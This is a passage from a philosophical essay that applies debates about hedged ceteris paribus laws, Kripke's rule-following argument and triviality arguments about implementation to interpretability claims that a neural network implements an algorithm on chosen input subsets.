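The number b₁ is the average change in Y when X₁ rises by one and X₂ stays the same. The term e contains the effects of everything the equation leaves out. On this reading, part of the hedge refers to the listed variables and the rest to e. Researchers can measure how large e is without knowing all its causes, so the unlisted factors no longer make the claim untestable. The estimate of b₁ is reliable only if those factors do not vary systematically with X₁, and researchers need other evidence for that.

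### Standards for a hedge with content

Earman and Roberts also set out what a hedged law would have to achieve to deserve the name. Together with the other proposals, this gives six standards that apply to any claim limited to favourable conditions:

1. It must be possible to tell whether the conditions hold without first checking whether the prediction came true. Lange requires this of the reasons for calling a factor disturbing, and Pietroski and Rey require something similar of each interfering factor. The four-minute runner fails.
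2. Changing the first property must change the second in at least some cases, as Woodward and Hitchcock require. The claim about spheres fails.
3. The claim must be at least approximately true in most of the cases for which its users intend it, and they must be able to say which cases those are. This comes from Earman and Roberts, and Schurz's normality account has a similar requirement. The claim about clouds fails.
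4. There must be no condition that the science can describe and bring about at will, and that makes the claim badly wrong. Earman and Roberts take this from Mott. The price law fails if it ignores price caps, though economists can add them as an explicit condition.
5. The claim's predictions must stop failing after a finite number of errors, as Glymour requires, even if the inquirer goes on revising the conditions. The conditions must also hold often enough to matter.
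6. Users must settle what the claim is about before they decide which exceptions to excuse. This follows from Strevens, and the attempt to rescue the law about inflation fails it.

A claim need not meet all six standards to be worth making. "Sperm fertilise eggs" fails the third but meets the sixth, because it is a claim about a mechanism. If people use a claim for prediction, it must meet the third standard, because they need to know how often they can rely on it.

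Earman and Roberts think that the laws of thermodynamics meet their version of the third standard. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles, gives a precise sense in which visible violations are extremely unlikely. But physicists do not normally attach "other things being equal" to those laws. In psychology and economics, where the phrase is common, nobody can say exactly what "most of the intended cases" means. Earman and Roberts therefore regard a hedge as a sign that scientists have found a pattern that often holds but do not yet know where it holds.

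## Whether claims limited to chosen inputs are empty in the same way

When an algorithm fits a network on only some inputs, a researcher can limit the claim to those inputs. Economists similarly add "other things being equal" to the price law. If that hedge means the price law could never turn out to be false, limiting a claim about a network to inputs the algorithm fits may have the same effect.

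Interpretability researchers already want their claims to be open to refutation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines the field as the study of explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable. But the philosophers who attacked hedged laws were writing about economics, psychology and biology, and interpretability researchers judge whether a claim is empty by the standards of their own experiments. Applying the philosophers' arguments to neural networks goes beyond what either group wrote, and it works only to the extent that the parts of a hedged law correspond to the parts of a claim limited to chosen inputs.

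### Matching the parts

| Hedged law | Claim limited to chosen inputs |
|---|---|
| The law: when demand rises, the price rises | The algorithm and its alignment map: when a location takes its source value, the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts |
| A case: one market in which demand rises | One interchange intervention, with its base and source |
| "Other things being equal" | "When base and source both belong to the subset" |
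| An exception: the price stays the same | A failed intervention |
| A completer: a condition that, together with the rise in demand, guarantees a higher price | A description of the subset in terms of the inputs, such as "questions about the first three statements or the last" |

Fodor's idea of a completer applies here almost unchanged. The intervention replaces the realiser, and the completer is the condition that both inputs fit the description.

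Fodor's rule that a completer must not guarantee the outcome by itself is useful here. Interventions on the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B nearly always succeed when both cities are English-speaking, but the model answers "English" for such a city even without the intervention. The description "both cities are English-speaking" therefore guarantees the answer by itself and is not a completer. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues ruled out the same kind of subset by requiring subsets to include both relations between nouns.

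The comparison fits the cases themselves less well. An economist can sort markets one at a time into favourable and unfavourable ones. An intervention involves two inputs, but a researcher choosing a subset selects single inputs, not pairs, so dropping an input also drops any successful interventions that use it. For the adder that stops at 20, 916,000 of the million interventions succeed, but the largest set of inputs with no failures covers only 518,400 of them. Limiting the claim to that set excludes all the failures, but also more than two fifths of the successes.

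### Three ways to be empty

Suppose a researcher claims that the network matches the algorithm on the set D, and defines D as a set of inputs on which every intervention succeeds:

$$\forall\, b, s \in D:\quad N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

If D is chosen as a set of inputs on which every intervention gives the result the algorithm predicts, then the claim that the network implements the algorithm on D is true by definition, whatever the network does. D is never empty, provided the network and the algorithm both give the right answer on at least one input. That input forms a perfect set by itself, because an intervention with the same base and source changes nothing. Every such network therefore "implements" every such algorithm on at least one input. The claim is like a law that holds "unless something interferes", where interference just means that the law failed.

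A milder form of the problem arises when a search enforces a minimum score. Li and colleagues reported accuracy of about 98 percent within the English-speaking and Spanish-speaking sets, but this mostly repeats their entry requirement that 98 percent of pairs succeed. Their finding was that the cities in each set shared a language, which the search did not guarantee.

Naming the inputs removes the circularity. If D is a list of 98 particular examples, one failed intervention among them refutes the claim. But a claim can be refutable and still hold for almost any network. A search through many inputs will find a small set on which every intervention succeeds, even when successes and failures have no pattern, so finding one is weak evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

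Each additional choice makes a good result more likely to arise by chance. In 2020, Geiger and colleagues chose among 36 locations in BERT. They first dropped the inputs with the fewest effective pairs, down to a threshold, and then those with the fewest successful pairs until a perfect set remained. They tried thresholds from 1 to 10 and kept the best results.

The ten thresholds do not affect their estimate of what chance could produce, because the estimate counts every perfect set among the examples, whether or not the search finds it. The choice of location could multiply the expected number of perfect sets by at most 36, which would still leave it below one in a million for sets of any given size above 20. Their assumption that chance joins half of the pairs affects the estimate far more.

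A subset can also be easy to describe and far larger than expected by chance, yet still test nothing of interest. This is true of the English-speaking cities and of any other subset where the algorithm's variable has the same value for every input.

Researchers can still legitimately limit a claim to certain inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) formally defines one such limited relation, "interchange abstraction", for cases where researchers cannot check a match on arbitrary internal states and must settle for states that the network itself produces, or only some of them. Even a score of 100 percent therefore holds only for the inputs that supplied the interventions. The problem arises when researchers use the results of the interventions to decide which inputs the claim covers.

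### Every failure has a cause

Pietroski and Rey accept a hedged law if an independent factor explains each of its exceptions. A researcher might similarly defend a claim limited to chosen inputs by explaining every failed intervention instead of merely excluding it. Unfortunately, researchers can always find such explanations in a network.

In the three-unit adding network, the first unit holds x + y but has an output weight of zero. Someone might claim that, other things being equal, the network uses this unit's value to compute its answer, but about 93 percent of interventions on the unit fail.

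This happens because the first unit's weight is zero and the second unit already holds the whole sum. The explanation is independent of the failure, since it also accounts for the network's correct answers on ordinary inputs, and it covers all the other failures too. "Holds x + y" and "outputs the predicted sum" are legitimate terms in the study of networks. The claim therefore meets all three of Pietroski and Rey's conditions, and so does the rival claim that the network uses this unit as its record of x alone. Yet both claims are false, for the same reason that the failures occur.

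Schurz's proof explains why the condition excludes so little. The proof assumes deterministic causes, so a hedged law can still fail Pietroski and Rey's test when the process involves chance, as radioactive decay does. This exception doesn't apply to a network, because its weights and activations fix its output completely. A chatbot may pick its next word at random, but only after the network has computed the probabilities, and an intervention can be judged by those.

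In psychology, a cause may exist that nobody can find, so the promise to explain every exception may be impossible to keep. In a network, researchers can record and change every activation. Geiger and colleagues made this point in 2021, calling networks "completely closed and controlled systems". They meant this as an advantage, and for most purposes it is, but it also means that a researcher can always keep Pietroski and Rey's promise for any proposed algorithm.

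A further problem is that outside factors can't explain a network's failures. Pietroski and Rey think of a hedged law as describing a "closed" system, one considered apart from outside factors, and they expect those factors to explain the exceptions. An earthquake, for example, can keep the price of bread from rising without casting doubt on economics. During an interchange intervention, the researcher's swap is the only outside influence on the network, so whatever causes a failure is part of the computation that the algorithm is supposed to describe.

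### Requiring a separate mechanism

A stricter condition would accept an excuse only if the cause is a distinct mechanism, and not just whatever activations happened to precede the wrong output. One way to test this is to switch the mechanism off and repeat the failed intervention. If I is the suspected mechanism, the researcher checks whether

$$N_{L \leftarrow s,\; I\ \text{off}}(b) = A_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$$

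The adder whose output is capped at 20 passes the test. Removing the cap makes all 84,000 failed interventions succeed and doesn't break any that already succeeded. The cap also affects ordinary inputs, which is why the network answers 20 for 9 + 9 + 9. A researcher can reasonably say that the network adds x and y, then adds z, and that a separate mechanism sometimes interferes.

The network with the zero weight fails the same test. It has no interfering part that could be switched off to make the first unit matter. Switching off the second unit, which determines the answer, makes the network output 0 instead of the predicted sum. To make the first unit matter, the researcher would have to give it a new output weight, which would create a different network.

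This is an improvement, but it needs restrictions of its own. A researcher who can choose different activations for each failure and set them to any value can overwrite the last layer to produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The researcher must therefore switch off the same mechanism for all the failures, or at least for a large group of them, and decide in advance what "off" means. The interventions that succeeded before must also still succeed. Even then, trained networks often use the same neurons for several purposes, so it may be impossible to switch off one mechanism without disturbing others.

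The network's outputs when an intervention fails can provide further evidence. When Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger's position hypothesis failed in the middle of a long list, the model often gave the word predicted from the name or the pointer. Noise would have been unlikely to favour those words.

Once researchers have found such a mechanism, however, they can usually add it to the algorithm. The adder then needs a final step that caps the sum at 20, and GPT-2's formula needs a variable for "A and B". The claim no longer has to be limited to chosen inputs. Earman and colleagues used a similar argument against hedged laws, saying that if scientists can check a condition, they might as well state it in place of the hedge. This is a serious threat to economists, who cannot list all the conditions, but it helps people who study networks, because adding the mechanism makes the algorithm a better description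 of the network.

### A list that anyone can check

Kowalenko sorts the standard objections to hedged laws into four: that they are vague, untestable, vacuous or false. A claim about a perfect set avoids three of these once the researcher publishes the list of inputs. The claim is not vague, because any input is either on the list or not. It is true of the interventions the researcher ran, and anyone with the network's weights can test it again. Retesting takes 9,604 interventions for the 2020 set of 98 examples and 146,689 for the 2021 set of 383.

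The most important difference between the two debates is that a claim about a network can come with a list of the inputs it covers. Earman and colleagues complained that nobody can test a hedged law without first knowing that nothing is interfering. Economists can't find this out by rerunning the 1970s with one factor changed, but a second researcher can check whether an input is on the list before running any test on it.

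But the second researcher will learn very little. The network is deterministic, and the first researcher chose the inputs because these same interventions had succeeded on them. Barring a mistake or a difference in rounding, they will succeed again.

"All the fruits in my basket are red" is a standard philosophical example of a generalisation that is true and easy to check but is not a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses it to illustrate Lange's account, in which laws stay true under a wide range of suppositions about how things might have been. The sentence about the basket does not, because the owner might have wanted to add a green fruit. If the owner let in only red fruits, the sentence describes the owner's choices rather than anything about fruit. Similarly, a claim limited to a perfect set found by search mostly describes how the inputs were chosen.

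A claim limited to chosen inputs is not empty in entirely the same way, because it already concerns what would happen under changes. When enough of the interventions are effective, the relation between the location and the output is invariant in Woodward and Hitchcock's sense. However, the list contains thousands of facts about only 98 examples and implies nothing about any other example.

Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Geiger, Harding and Icard find it hard to see what more than a causal abstraction anyone could demand for one precisely specified behaviour of one system at one time. But they add that researchers are almost never in this situation, because researchers observe a small sample of what a system does and want to know about the rest. They may also want to predict the effects of further training, and the task often has no sharp boundary.

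Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. A child who has learned the general algorithm and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state in the child's head represents sameness only within a limited domain, if at all.

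That conclusion is also limited to chosen inputs, but it isn't empty. "Shapes and faces" includes ones the child has never seen, so the next trial could prove it wrong. Geiger, Harding and Icard raise the same concern about networks, that a variable might exist only on the narrow range of inputs researchers used to find it. If the researchers can say what that range is, they have learned something about the network.

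### Five tests for a chosen subset

A claim about a subset has content to the extent that it passes five tests:

1. Someone can describe the subset in terms of the inputs, preferably before the search.
2. Interventions on new inputs that fit the description also succeed.
3. Many of the interventions within the subset should change the output.
4. Rival algorithms do worse on the same inputs.
5. The subset is larger than the same search would find if the algorithm were wrong.

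The table applies them to subsets from published experiments and to the adder that stops at 20.

| Subset | Description | New inputs | Effective interventions | Rivals | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 98 of 2,678 noun examples | Only a narrow vocabulary, noticed afterwards | Not reported | Many | Not reported | Far beyond chance if half of the pairs succeed at random |
| BERT, 383 of 1,000 examples with quantifiers | None | Not reported | At least one pair | All 22 do worse, the closest by 11 inputs | Far beyond chance |
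| GPT-2, 56 of 64 Boolean formulas | None | None left to test | Not required | Single algorithms cover less than half | 8 more than a location with no effect |
| GPT-2, inputs where "A and B" is false | Found by the search | Membership is predictable | Many | One does equally well | Well beyond chance |
| Llama, English-speaking cities | Found by the search | Membership is predictable | None | Not needed | No evidence, since a location with no effect would also pass |
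| Gemma, questions about the ends of a list | Roughly known beforehand | 90 percent succeed | Most | Worse at the ends, in an earlier study | Far beyond chance |
| Adder, x + y at most 11 | Found by the search | All succeed | 90 percent | One does equally well | Far beyond chance |

A description matters because it leaves the researcher fewer sets of inputs to choose from. There are about 10¹⁸¹ ways to pick 98 examples out of 2,678, and a search could return any of them. Li and colleagues' rule for Gemma, which selects questions about the first three statements or the last, is one of only 1,024 ways to choose among ten positions. The researchers could have described the inputs by something other than position, but even a thousand alternatives, each allowing as many choices, would bring the total to only about a million.

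Their rule was also partly known in advance. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger had already found that position matters most near the ends of a list. The search produced the same result without using their finding, and it also located the exact boundaries. Only 24 percent of pairs among the 512 sampled questions succeeded in both directions. If those successes were distributed randomly, the largest set in which every pair succeeded would have seven or eight questions. Four of the ten positions would account for about 200 questions.

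On new inputs, the rule gave an interchange accuracy of 90 percent, and 81 percent of pairs succeeded in both directions. If the four positions are equally common, three quarters of the interventions should change the answer. At least 87 percent of those would have succeeded, even if all the failures were among them. This subset is the best supported of those published, although the match is approximate.

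New inputs are valuable because the researcher has not selected them by their results. If 90 percent of pairs succeed by chance, a search through 1,000 inputs finds a set of about 69 in which every pair succeeds. Ten new inputs that fit a fixed description would form such a set less than one time in a hundred. Ten unselected inputs can therefore be better evidence than dozens of selected ones, as long as the description doesn't merely pick out inputs that share the variable's value.

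For the 2020 experiment, the researchers ran interventions on every pair of examples in the dataset, which left none for such a test. They note that the largest set uses only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, which suggests a partial description of the set. If those 13 nouns are about as common as the others, around 500 examples contain them, but only 98 of these are in the set, so something else must separate the 98 from the rest. Someone could look for that difference and then write new sentences to test it.

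Pîslar and colleagues used all 64 possible inputs for the Boolean formulas, so there are no new inputs to which their claims might fail to extend. A researcher could still build the parts from half of the interventions and test them on the other half, which would show whether the parts depend on accidental features of the alignment map.

The subset on which "A and B" is false shows why rival explanations are needed. It does well on the other tests, even though the location holds C and not the final answer. If A, B and C are each true half of the time, a location that holds only C would score 81 percent over all inputs when tested against the algorithm that stores the final answer. Li and colleagues measured about 78 percent, so the rival explains both the overall result and the perfect score on the subset.

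Limiting a claim to fewer inputs never helps rule out a rival algorithm, because any algorithm that matches the network on all inputs also matches it on a subset. It also makes algorithms that differ only on the excluded inputs impossible to tell apart. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several algorithms can match the same network under interventions even without a search for favourable inputs. Researchers who have chosen a subset should therefore look for rivals on the inputs they left out.

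The claim that the adder adds x and y and then z on its 720 inputs is true and far from empty. The network passes nearly all the tests. About 90 percent of the interventions within these inputs should change the sum, and all of them succeed. A location with no effect would yield at most 100 inputs, and so would an algorithm in which the location holds only x.

It puts the limit in the wrong place, and only the test of rivals reveals this. The algorithm with a cap at 20 does equally well on the 720 inputs and also matches the network on all the others.

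## Telling an error from a different algorithm

The adder whose output stops at 20 can be described in two ways: as adding three digits with a cap that interferes with large sums, or as running an algorithm whose last step is the cap. Both descriptions predict the same output under every intervention, but 20 is a wrong answer to 9 + 9 + 9 only under the first. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains the best-known argument that facts about what a person or machine does cannot settle whether an output is an error or the correct result of a different rule.

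### Addition and quaddition

Kripke found the argument in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains, he presented it as a problem that Wittgenstein's text had raised for him. Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 and now meets 68 + 57. The person answers 125. A sceptic asks what makes them so sure that "+" used to mean addition and not quaddition. In the form that Sider gives in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, quaddition is

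$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If "+" meant quaddition, 5 is the answer consistent with the person's past use. The earlier sums can't show which function the person meant, because addition and quaddition agree on all of them, and the person never gave themselves a separate instruction about 68 + 57.

Interventions can't distinguish addition from quaddition either while both numbers stay below 57. Quaddition can be an algorithm with two intermediate variables. S is x + y, and C is 1 if both numbers are below 57 and 0 otherwise. The algorithm outputs S when C is 1 and 5 when C is 0. The algorithm for addition computes only S and outputs it. The numbers from 0 to 56 form 3,249 inputs and so 10,556,001 ordered pairs of base and source. For every pair, giving S its source value makes both algorithms output the source's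 sum. C is 1 on all these inputs, so swapping it changes nothing. A network that matches addition perfectly on them may therefore match quaddition equally well. A claim limited to these inputs fails the test of rivals from the previous section.

Outside the range, the algorithms give different outputs. With (68, 57) as the base and S taken from (20, 30), addition gives 50 and quaddition gives 5. A researcher can run this test on a network, but no finite series of tests can rule out a version of quaddition whose threshold lies above the largest number tried. If the network outputs 5, it may have computed quaddition correctly or addition incorrectly.

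### Excluding mistakes

One answer to the sceptic appeals to dispositions. Kripke describes it in a passage that the philosopher Henry Jackman quotes. On this account, to have meant addition is to have been disposed to answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57. But people are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry would answer 115. If people mean whatever function they are disposed to compute, 115 is the correct value of the function this person means, so they have made no mistake.

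Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, uses the word "horse" to explain the same difficulty. On a dark night, a person may apply the word to a cow that looks like a horse. The simple dispositional account then implies that the word means "horse or cow", and that the person was right. Appealing to other speakers doesn't help, because 17,000 people with similar eyesight would make the same mistake.

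A more careful account counts only the dispositions that people have under ideal conditions. Boghossian requires that these conditions make error impossible and that their description not mention meanings or beliefs, since those are what the account is meant to explain. He argues that no description can meet both requirements, because what people judge depends on what else they believe. Someone may take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because they think magpies look like that, or because they think only magpies live nearby. Endlessly many beliefs could lead to this mistake, and to describe conditions that exclude them all, we would already need to know what makes a belief the belief it is.

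The part of this argument about beliefs is weaker against claims about networks, because a researcher can describe a network's internal conditions as activations. The circularity is harder to avoid, because a researcher who sets aside the runs in which the network "went wrong" has already chosen the algorithm by which to judge them.

### Fodor's defence of idealisation

Nobody can add two numbers that are too long to read in a lifetime, so a person's actual dispositions cover only part of addition. *How (not) to think about idealisation and ceteris paribus-laws* (Kowalenko, 2009) quotes Kripke's mocking version of the obvious reply, that the person would produce the right sum if their brain were stuffed with extra matter and a magic elixir prolonged their life. Kripke wanted to leave such speculation to "science fiction writers and futurologists".

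Jerry Fodor, whose idea of completers came up earlier, replied that scientists idealise in this way all the time. The ideal gas law,

$$PV = nRT,$$

relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas whose molecules do not attract one another. Physicists accept it, although nobody knows what else would be true in a world without those attractions. Fodor thought we can likewise hold that people with unlimited memory would be able to add any two numbers, without knowing what else would be true of such people.

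Boghossian accepts Fodor's answer to Kripke's complaint but points out that it doesn't justify every idealisation. The fact that a much bigger and faster tortoise could outrun a hare doesn't show that an ordinary tortoise can. Nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations reveal an ability that a thing has and which replace the thing with a different one.

The philosopher Martin Kusch (2005) proposed three marks of a legitimate idealisation, all of which the ideal gas law has. It belongs to an established theory, real gases come close to obeying it, and physicists can improve its predictions by adding the neglected attractions between molecules. Kusch argued that the law about unlimited memory has none of these marks.

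Kowalenko objects that good science doesn't always have them either. Suppose 99 equal forces push a particle in alternating directions, and a hundredth force is twice as strong. A scientist who discovers the forces one at a time has a more realistic description after each discovery, but the predicted total alternates between one unit and zero until the last force is included. Kowalenko also cites a study of mental arithmetic in which younger people took longer to answer, but accuracy didn't correlate with age. He concludes that children's working memory is less efficient, and that this memory is separate from whatever part of the mind understands arithmetic. If so, we can imagine a person having more memory without imagining a change in how they add.

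This is a fair reason to treat limited memory as an obstacle to adding. But it doesn't help us choose between addition and quaddition, because extra memory would also let someone who quadds answer 5 to longer questions.

The earlier test for interference, which switches off a suspected mechanism, has the same limit. In a network that runs the quaddition algorithm, holding C at 1 turns every output into the ordinary sum. By that test, the network is adding and a separate mechanism is interfering. But an engineer who wanted a machine for quaddition could have built this same network, and would call the mechanism part of the algorithm. The experiment is useful because it shows that the mechanism exists and what it does, but it can't show whether the mechanism is an error.

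### Machines and malfunction

In lectures in 1984, Kripke applied his argument to machines. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) reconstructs this version from a transcript. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, which explains mental states by their causal roles, much as a programmer describes the steps of a program without mentioning the hardware. The argument also applies to any claim that a physical object runs a particular program.

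No physical machine can multiply every pair of numbers. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length if it receives them one column at a time from the right, because it only has to remember the carry. But multiplication needs more memory as the numbers grow, and real machines eventually break down. Burgess therefore defines "nultiplication", which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero otherwise. It has the same value as multiplication for every input anyone will ever try.

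Kripke argues that a machine malfunctions only *as an implementation of some program*, so malfunctioning is not a physical property of the machine by itself. Burgess considers this the most important point in the lecture. It is Kripke's reply to the claim that a machine multiplies because it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. Jeff Buechner's *Two New Philosophical Problems for Robo-Ethics* illustrates the point with two functions, F and G, where the same computer is either working normally for F and broken for G, or the reverse. For example, a computer that answers 5 to 68 + 57 has malfunctioned if it was adding but is working correctly if it was quadding. A long record of correct sums doesn't settle which function it computes because, as Feser (2012) notes in *Kripke contra computationalism*, we can always suppose that the next output, on larger numbers than before, will be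 5.

A diagnostic tool can't settle the question, though Buechner considers the objection that it could. Such a tool can measure only the physical state of the circuits, and an engineer needs to know the intended function to call that state a fault. We seldom notice this with a pocket calculator because we know what its makers wanted. Kripke contrasts the calculator with an object that just fell from the sky.

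Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, replied that a minor addition to the standard account of computation avoids the circularity. One of his examples is a wire carrying voltage pulses. If n pulses stand for the number n, the wire computes the function f(n) = n. No wire will carry every possible number of pulses, but the laws of physics guarantee that an intact wire would transmit any number if nothing interfered. So a claim about infinitely many inputs can rest on physical laws and conditions of normal operation.

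Buechner (2011) defends Kripke's side in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, treating the case against functionalism as a consequence of Kripke's case against dispositions, including the extended versions of the dispositional account. On this view, appealing to "normal operation" is no less problematic than appealing to "ideal conditions". Suppose a wire in a device melts after a billion pulses. The device has failed if it is for computing f(n) = n, but it has worked if it is for computing the function that equals n up to a billion and stays at a billion from then on. In the second case, a wire that didn't melt would be faulty.

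Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, extends Kripke's argument to ordinary computers. The functions a computer might be computing form a tree, which branches wherever the computer may be either working normally or breaking down. Ten such points give 1,024 paths, or 59,049 if there are two kinds of breakdown. Buechner denies that this is a modest doubt that better evidence could remove. The computer's users can stipulate which function it computes, but Buechner leaves open which users have the authority to do so.

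Stabler's reply and Kripke's argument conflict less than they seem to. Burgess grants that "malfunctioning as an implementation of program T" arguably does express a physical property. Given a program and the physical conditions, anyone can test whether the wire behaves as the program requires, but the physical facts don't determine which program to test it against. Burgess adds that a full statement would also specify how to construe the machine as running the program, which is what an alignment map does in interpretability.

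Researchers who propose an algorithm and an alignment map have therefore made both choices. They can check the claim that the network, judged as an adder under this map, fails on certain inputs, and Kripke's argument doesn't undermine that claim. But they need a reason to judge the network by addition in the first place before they can say that it really is an adder and that any outputs that differ from the correct sum are errors.

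### One deviant pair

Geiger, Harding and Icard face this problem when they ask what a network's internal states represent. On the account they adopt, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state could be wrong. In the pairs task, an experimenter can make B2, the variable for the last two objects, wrong by setting it to 0 when both objects are smiling faces. The harder case is the network described earlier, which treats one unequal pair as equal without any intervention.

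Suppose there are ten possible objects, and the network makes this mistake only when the last two objects are a triangle and then a square. Of the 10,000 possible four-object inputs, 100 end in this pair, so the network is right 99 percent of the time. If it otherwise follows the algorithm, interchange accuracy for B2 is also 99 percent, because an intervention fails exactly when the source ends in a triangle and then a square. A second algorithm that includes the exception scores 100 percent.

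Strictly speaking, the network implements this second algorithm, and by that algorithm its state is never wrong in an ordinary run. The state stands for "the same, or a triangle and then a square", just as "horse" came to mean "horse or cow". Geiger and colleagues conclude that we can speak of misrepresentation only if we may prefer one algorithm to another that describes the network more accurately.

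Researchers already make such choices. When Feucht and colleagues accepted Llama's 114 as a match for 14, they treated the extra hundred as an error in the model's addition rather than a step in another algorithm. This was sensible because the rival explanation they wanted to exclude predicted the name of a month. But interchange accuracy as usually defined would have counted 114 as a failure.

### Simplicity

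Geiger and colleagues suggest that the algorithm without the exception may be the better explanation because it is simpler. Scientists do sometimes prefer a simpler equation to a more accurate one. Kowalenko gives two imperfect versions of Newton's law of gravity:

$$F = \frac{GmM}{r^2} + a, \qquad F = \frac{GmM}{r^2} + b\sin(\omega r)$$

If b is smaller than a, the second equation comes closer to the true force, but the first is closer in form to Newton's law, which has no wave in it. We can judge this closeness in form only because we already know the law. Researchers who study a trained network don't have independent knowledge of its algorithm.

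A preference for simplicity can also favor the more complicated algorithm. One measure of simplicity adds up the bits, or yes-or-no choices, needed to describe an algorithm and then everything it gets wrong. Ten objects form 90 unequal ordered pairs, so naming one pair as an exception takes about 6.5 bits. Listing the 100 wrong answers among the 10,000 inputs as unrelated errors takes about 800 bits, so the algorithm with the exception is a much better description on this measure. If the 100 failures had no pattern, writing them into the algorithm would also take about 800 bits, and the description would be no shorter.

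So this measure gives us a reason to treat scattered failures as errors and to count regular ones as part of the algorithm. Kusch drew a similar line for psychological laws. He thought a hedge should protect a law from random interference, but not from systematic failures that experimenters can reproduce. In a network every failure is reproducible, so we can separate the two kinds only by their pattern.

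Burgess reports two of Kripke's doubts about simplicity in general. The first was that nobody had worked out the relevant measure, and the second was that any human measure would itself need interpreting, which could raise the sceptic's question again. Counting bits partly answers the first, but the count depends on which operations the description may use without defining them. Followers of the philosopher David Lewis answer the second by claiming that some functions are more natural than others, whatever people think of them. Burgess finds this hard to believe, and even if it were true, it would give researchers no way to measure how natural a network's algorithm is.

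### Correction

A child who confuses two shapes may notice the mistake, or hear about it from a teacher, and do better next time. Geiger and colleagues, citing Cameron Buckner's *A forward-looking theory of content* (2022), suggest that this tendency to improve could justify calling the deviation an error. If the larger system around a network treats its wrong answer as an error, the simple algorithm may be an ideal that the network moves toward.

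This has an advantage over simplicity because it concerns a causal process that researchers can observe. But a trained network's weights normally stay fixed, so the network may have no tendency to correct anything on its own. Researchers could resume training and see whether the exception disappears. It probably will if the training data contain the triangle and the square with the correct label, but training may leave it in place if the data never contain that pair.

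The correction must also come from something other than the hypothesized algorithm. The single training step that made the AND network match its algorithm used the algorithm's prediction as the target, so it did not show that the network would approach the algorithm on its own. Training on a rival algorithm's predictions might have moved the network toward the rival.

Boghossian's point about the 17,000 people applies here too. If a second network checks the first and has the same blind spot, it will leave the exception uncorrected, so the lack of any correction would not show that the answer was right.

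### The purpose of training or design

The intentions of a calculator's makers determine which of its outputs are errors. *Computational Intention* explains how the same mathematical definition can serve as a specification for a program or as a theory of what the program does. Programmers may use the definition of the greatest common divisor as a specification, and then a program that gives a different result is wrong. Someone who finds the program on a scrap of paper may instead use the definition as a theory of what it does, in which case a different result shows that the theory is wrong.

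People who train a network usually specify what its outputs should be. If it should classify a triangle and a square as different, then classifying them as the same is an error, whatever computation produced that answer. But they seldom specify the steps in between, so an algorithm proposed after training is a hypothesis about those steps. A wrong output could mean that the network implements the right algorithm imperfectly, or that it correctly implements an algorithm that is wrong for the task, as a computer does when it runs a program with a bug.

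*On malfunctioning software* argues that whether software can malfunction as other artefacts do depends on the level at which we describe it. A network's multiplications and additions normally follow its weights exactly, even when its final answer is wrong. The algorithm describes a level between the arithmetic and the final answer, where usually nobody has specified what should happen. One exception is a network trained on interventions, such as Geiger, Wu and colleagues' AND network. They chose the intermediate variables in advance, so they can call a wrong value of V1 an error by their own specification.

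The grounds can also conflict. Suppose the people who prepared the training data labelled the triangle and the square "same" by accident. They wanted the algorithm without the exception, so judged by their purpose, the network's answer is an error. But further training on the same data would preserve that answer, and the bit count supports including the exception in the algorithm. A researcher can report that the network has learned the exception, that it came from the labels, and that the trainers didn't want it. A researcher who also calls it an error should say that the standard is the trainers' purpose.

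## How a free choice of mapping makes any algorithm fit

The alignment maps described so far have been simple, such as a single unit for each variable or a rotation of a layer, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be simple. Researchers who can use any map can make almost any algorithm fit a network that gives the right outputs, without excluding any inputs.

### Rocks and walls

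Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object runs every program of a certain simple kind. Suppose a program alternates between two states, A and B, and a rock in the sun measures 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees at one-minute intervals. If A stands for "20.1 or 20.3" and B for "20.2 or 20.4", the rock passes through A, B, A and B. Under a different grouping, it would run a different program. John Searle argued similarly in 1992 that some pattern of molecule movements in a wall matches the structure of WordStar, a word processor.

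Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that these arguments treat each state of the program as an undivided whole and place very few constraints on the mapping. The rock's mapping only relabels what happened and implies nothing about what the rock would have done if it had started in state B.

David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an implementation must get such hypothetical cases right too. But he found that an object with a clock and a dial could meet this requirement for any program without inputs, so he also required the program's states to have separate parts. Each part must correspond to a part of the object, and the object's parts must affect one another as the program specifies. Causal abstraction defines this idea exactly. Philosophers had generally presumed that such requirements would block the triviality arguments.

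### Any algorithm for the task

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the causal requirement does not block them. In their setting, an alignment map φ converts the activations of a layer into an equally long list of new coordinates. The map must be one-to-one, so that the experimenter can convert any list of coordinates back into activations, but otherwise it can be any function. To run an interchange intervention, the experimenter converts the base and source activations, takes the coordinates for variable V from the source and the rest from the base, and converts the result back:

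$$h = \phi^{-1}\left(\phi(h_s)_V,\; \phi(h_b)_{\text{rest}}\right)$$

Distributed alignment search follows the same procedure but allows only rotations.

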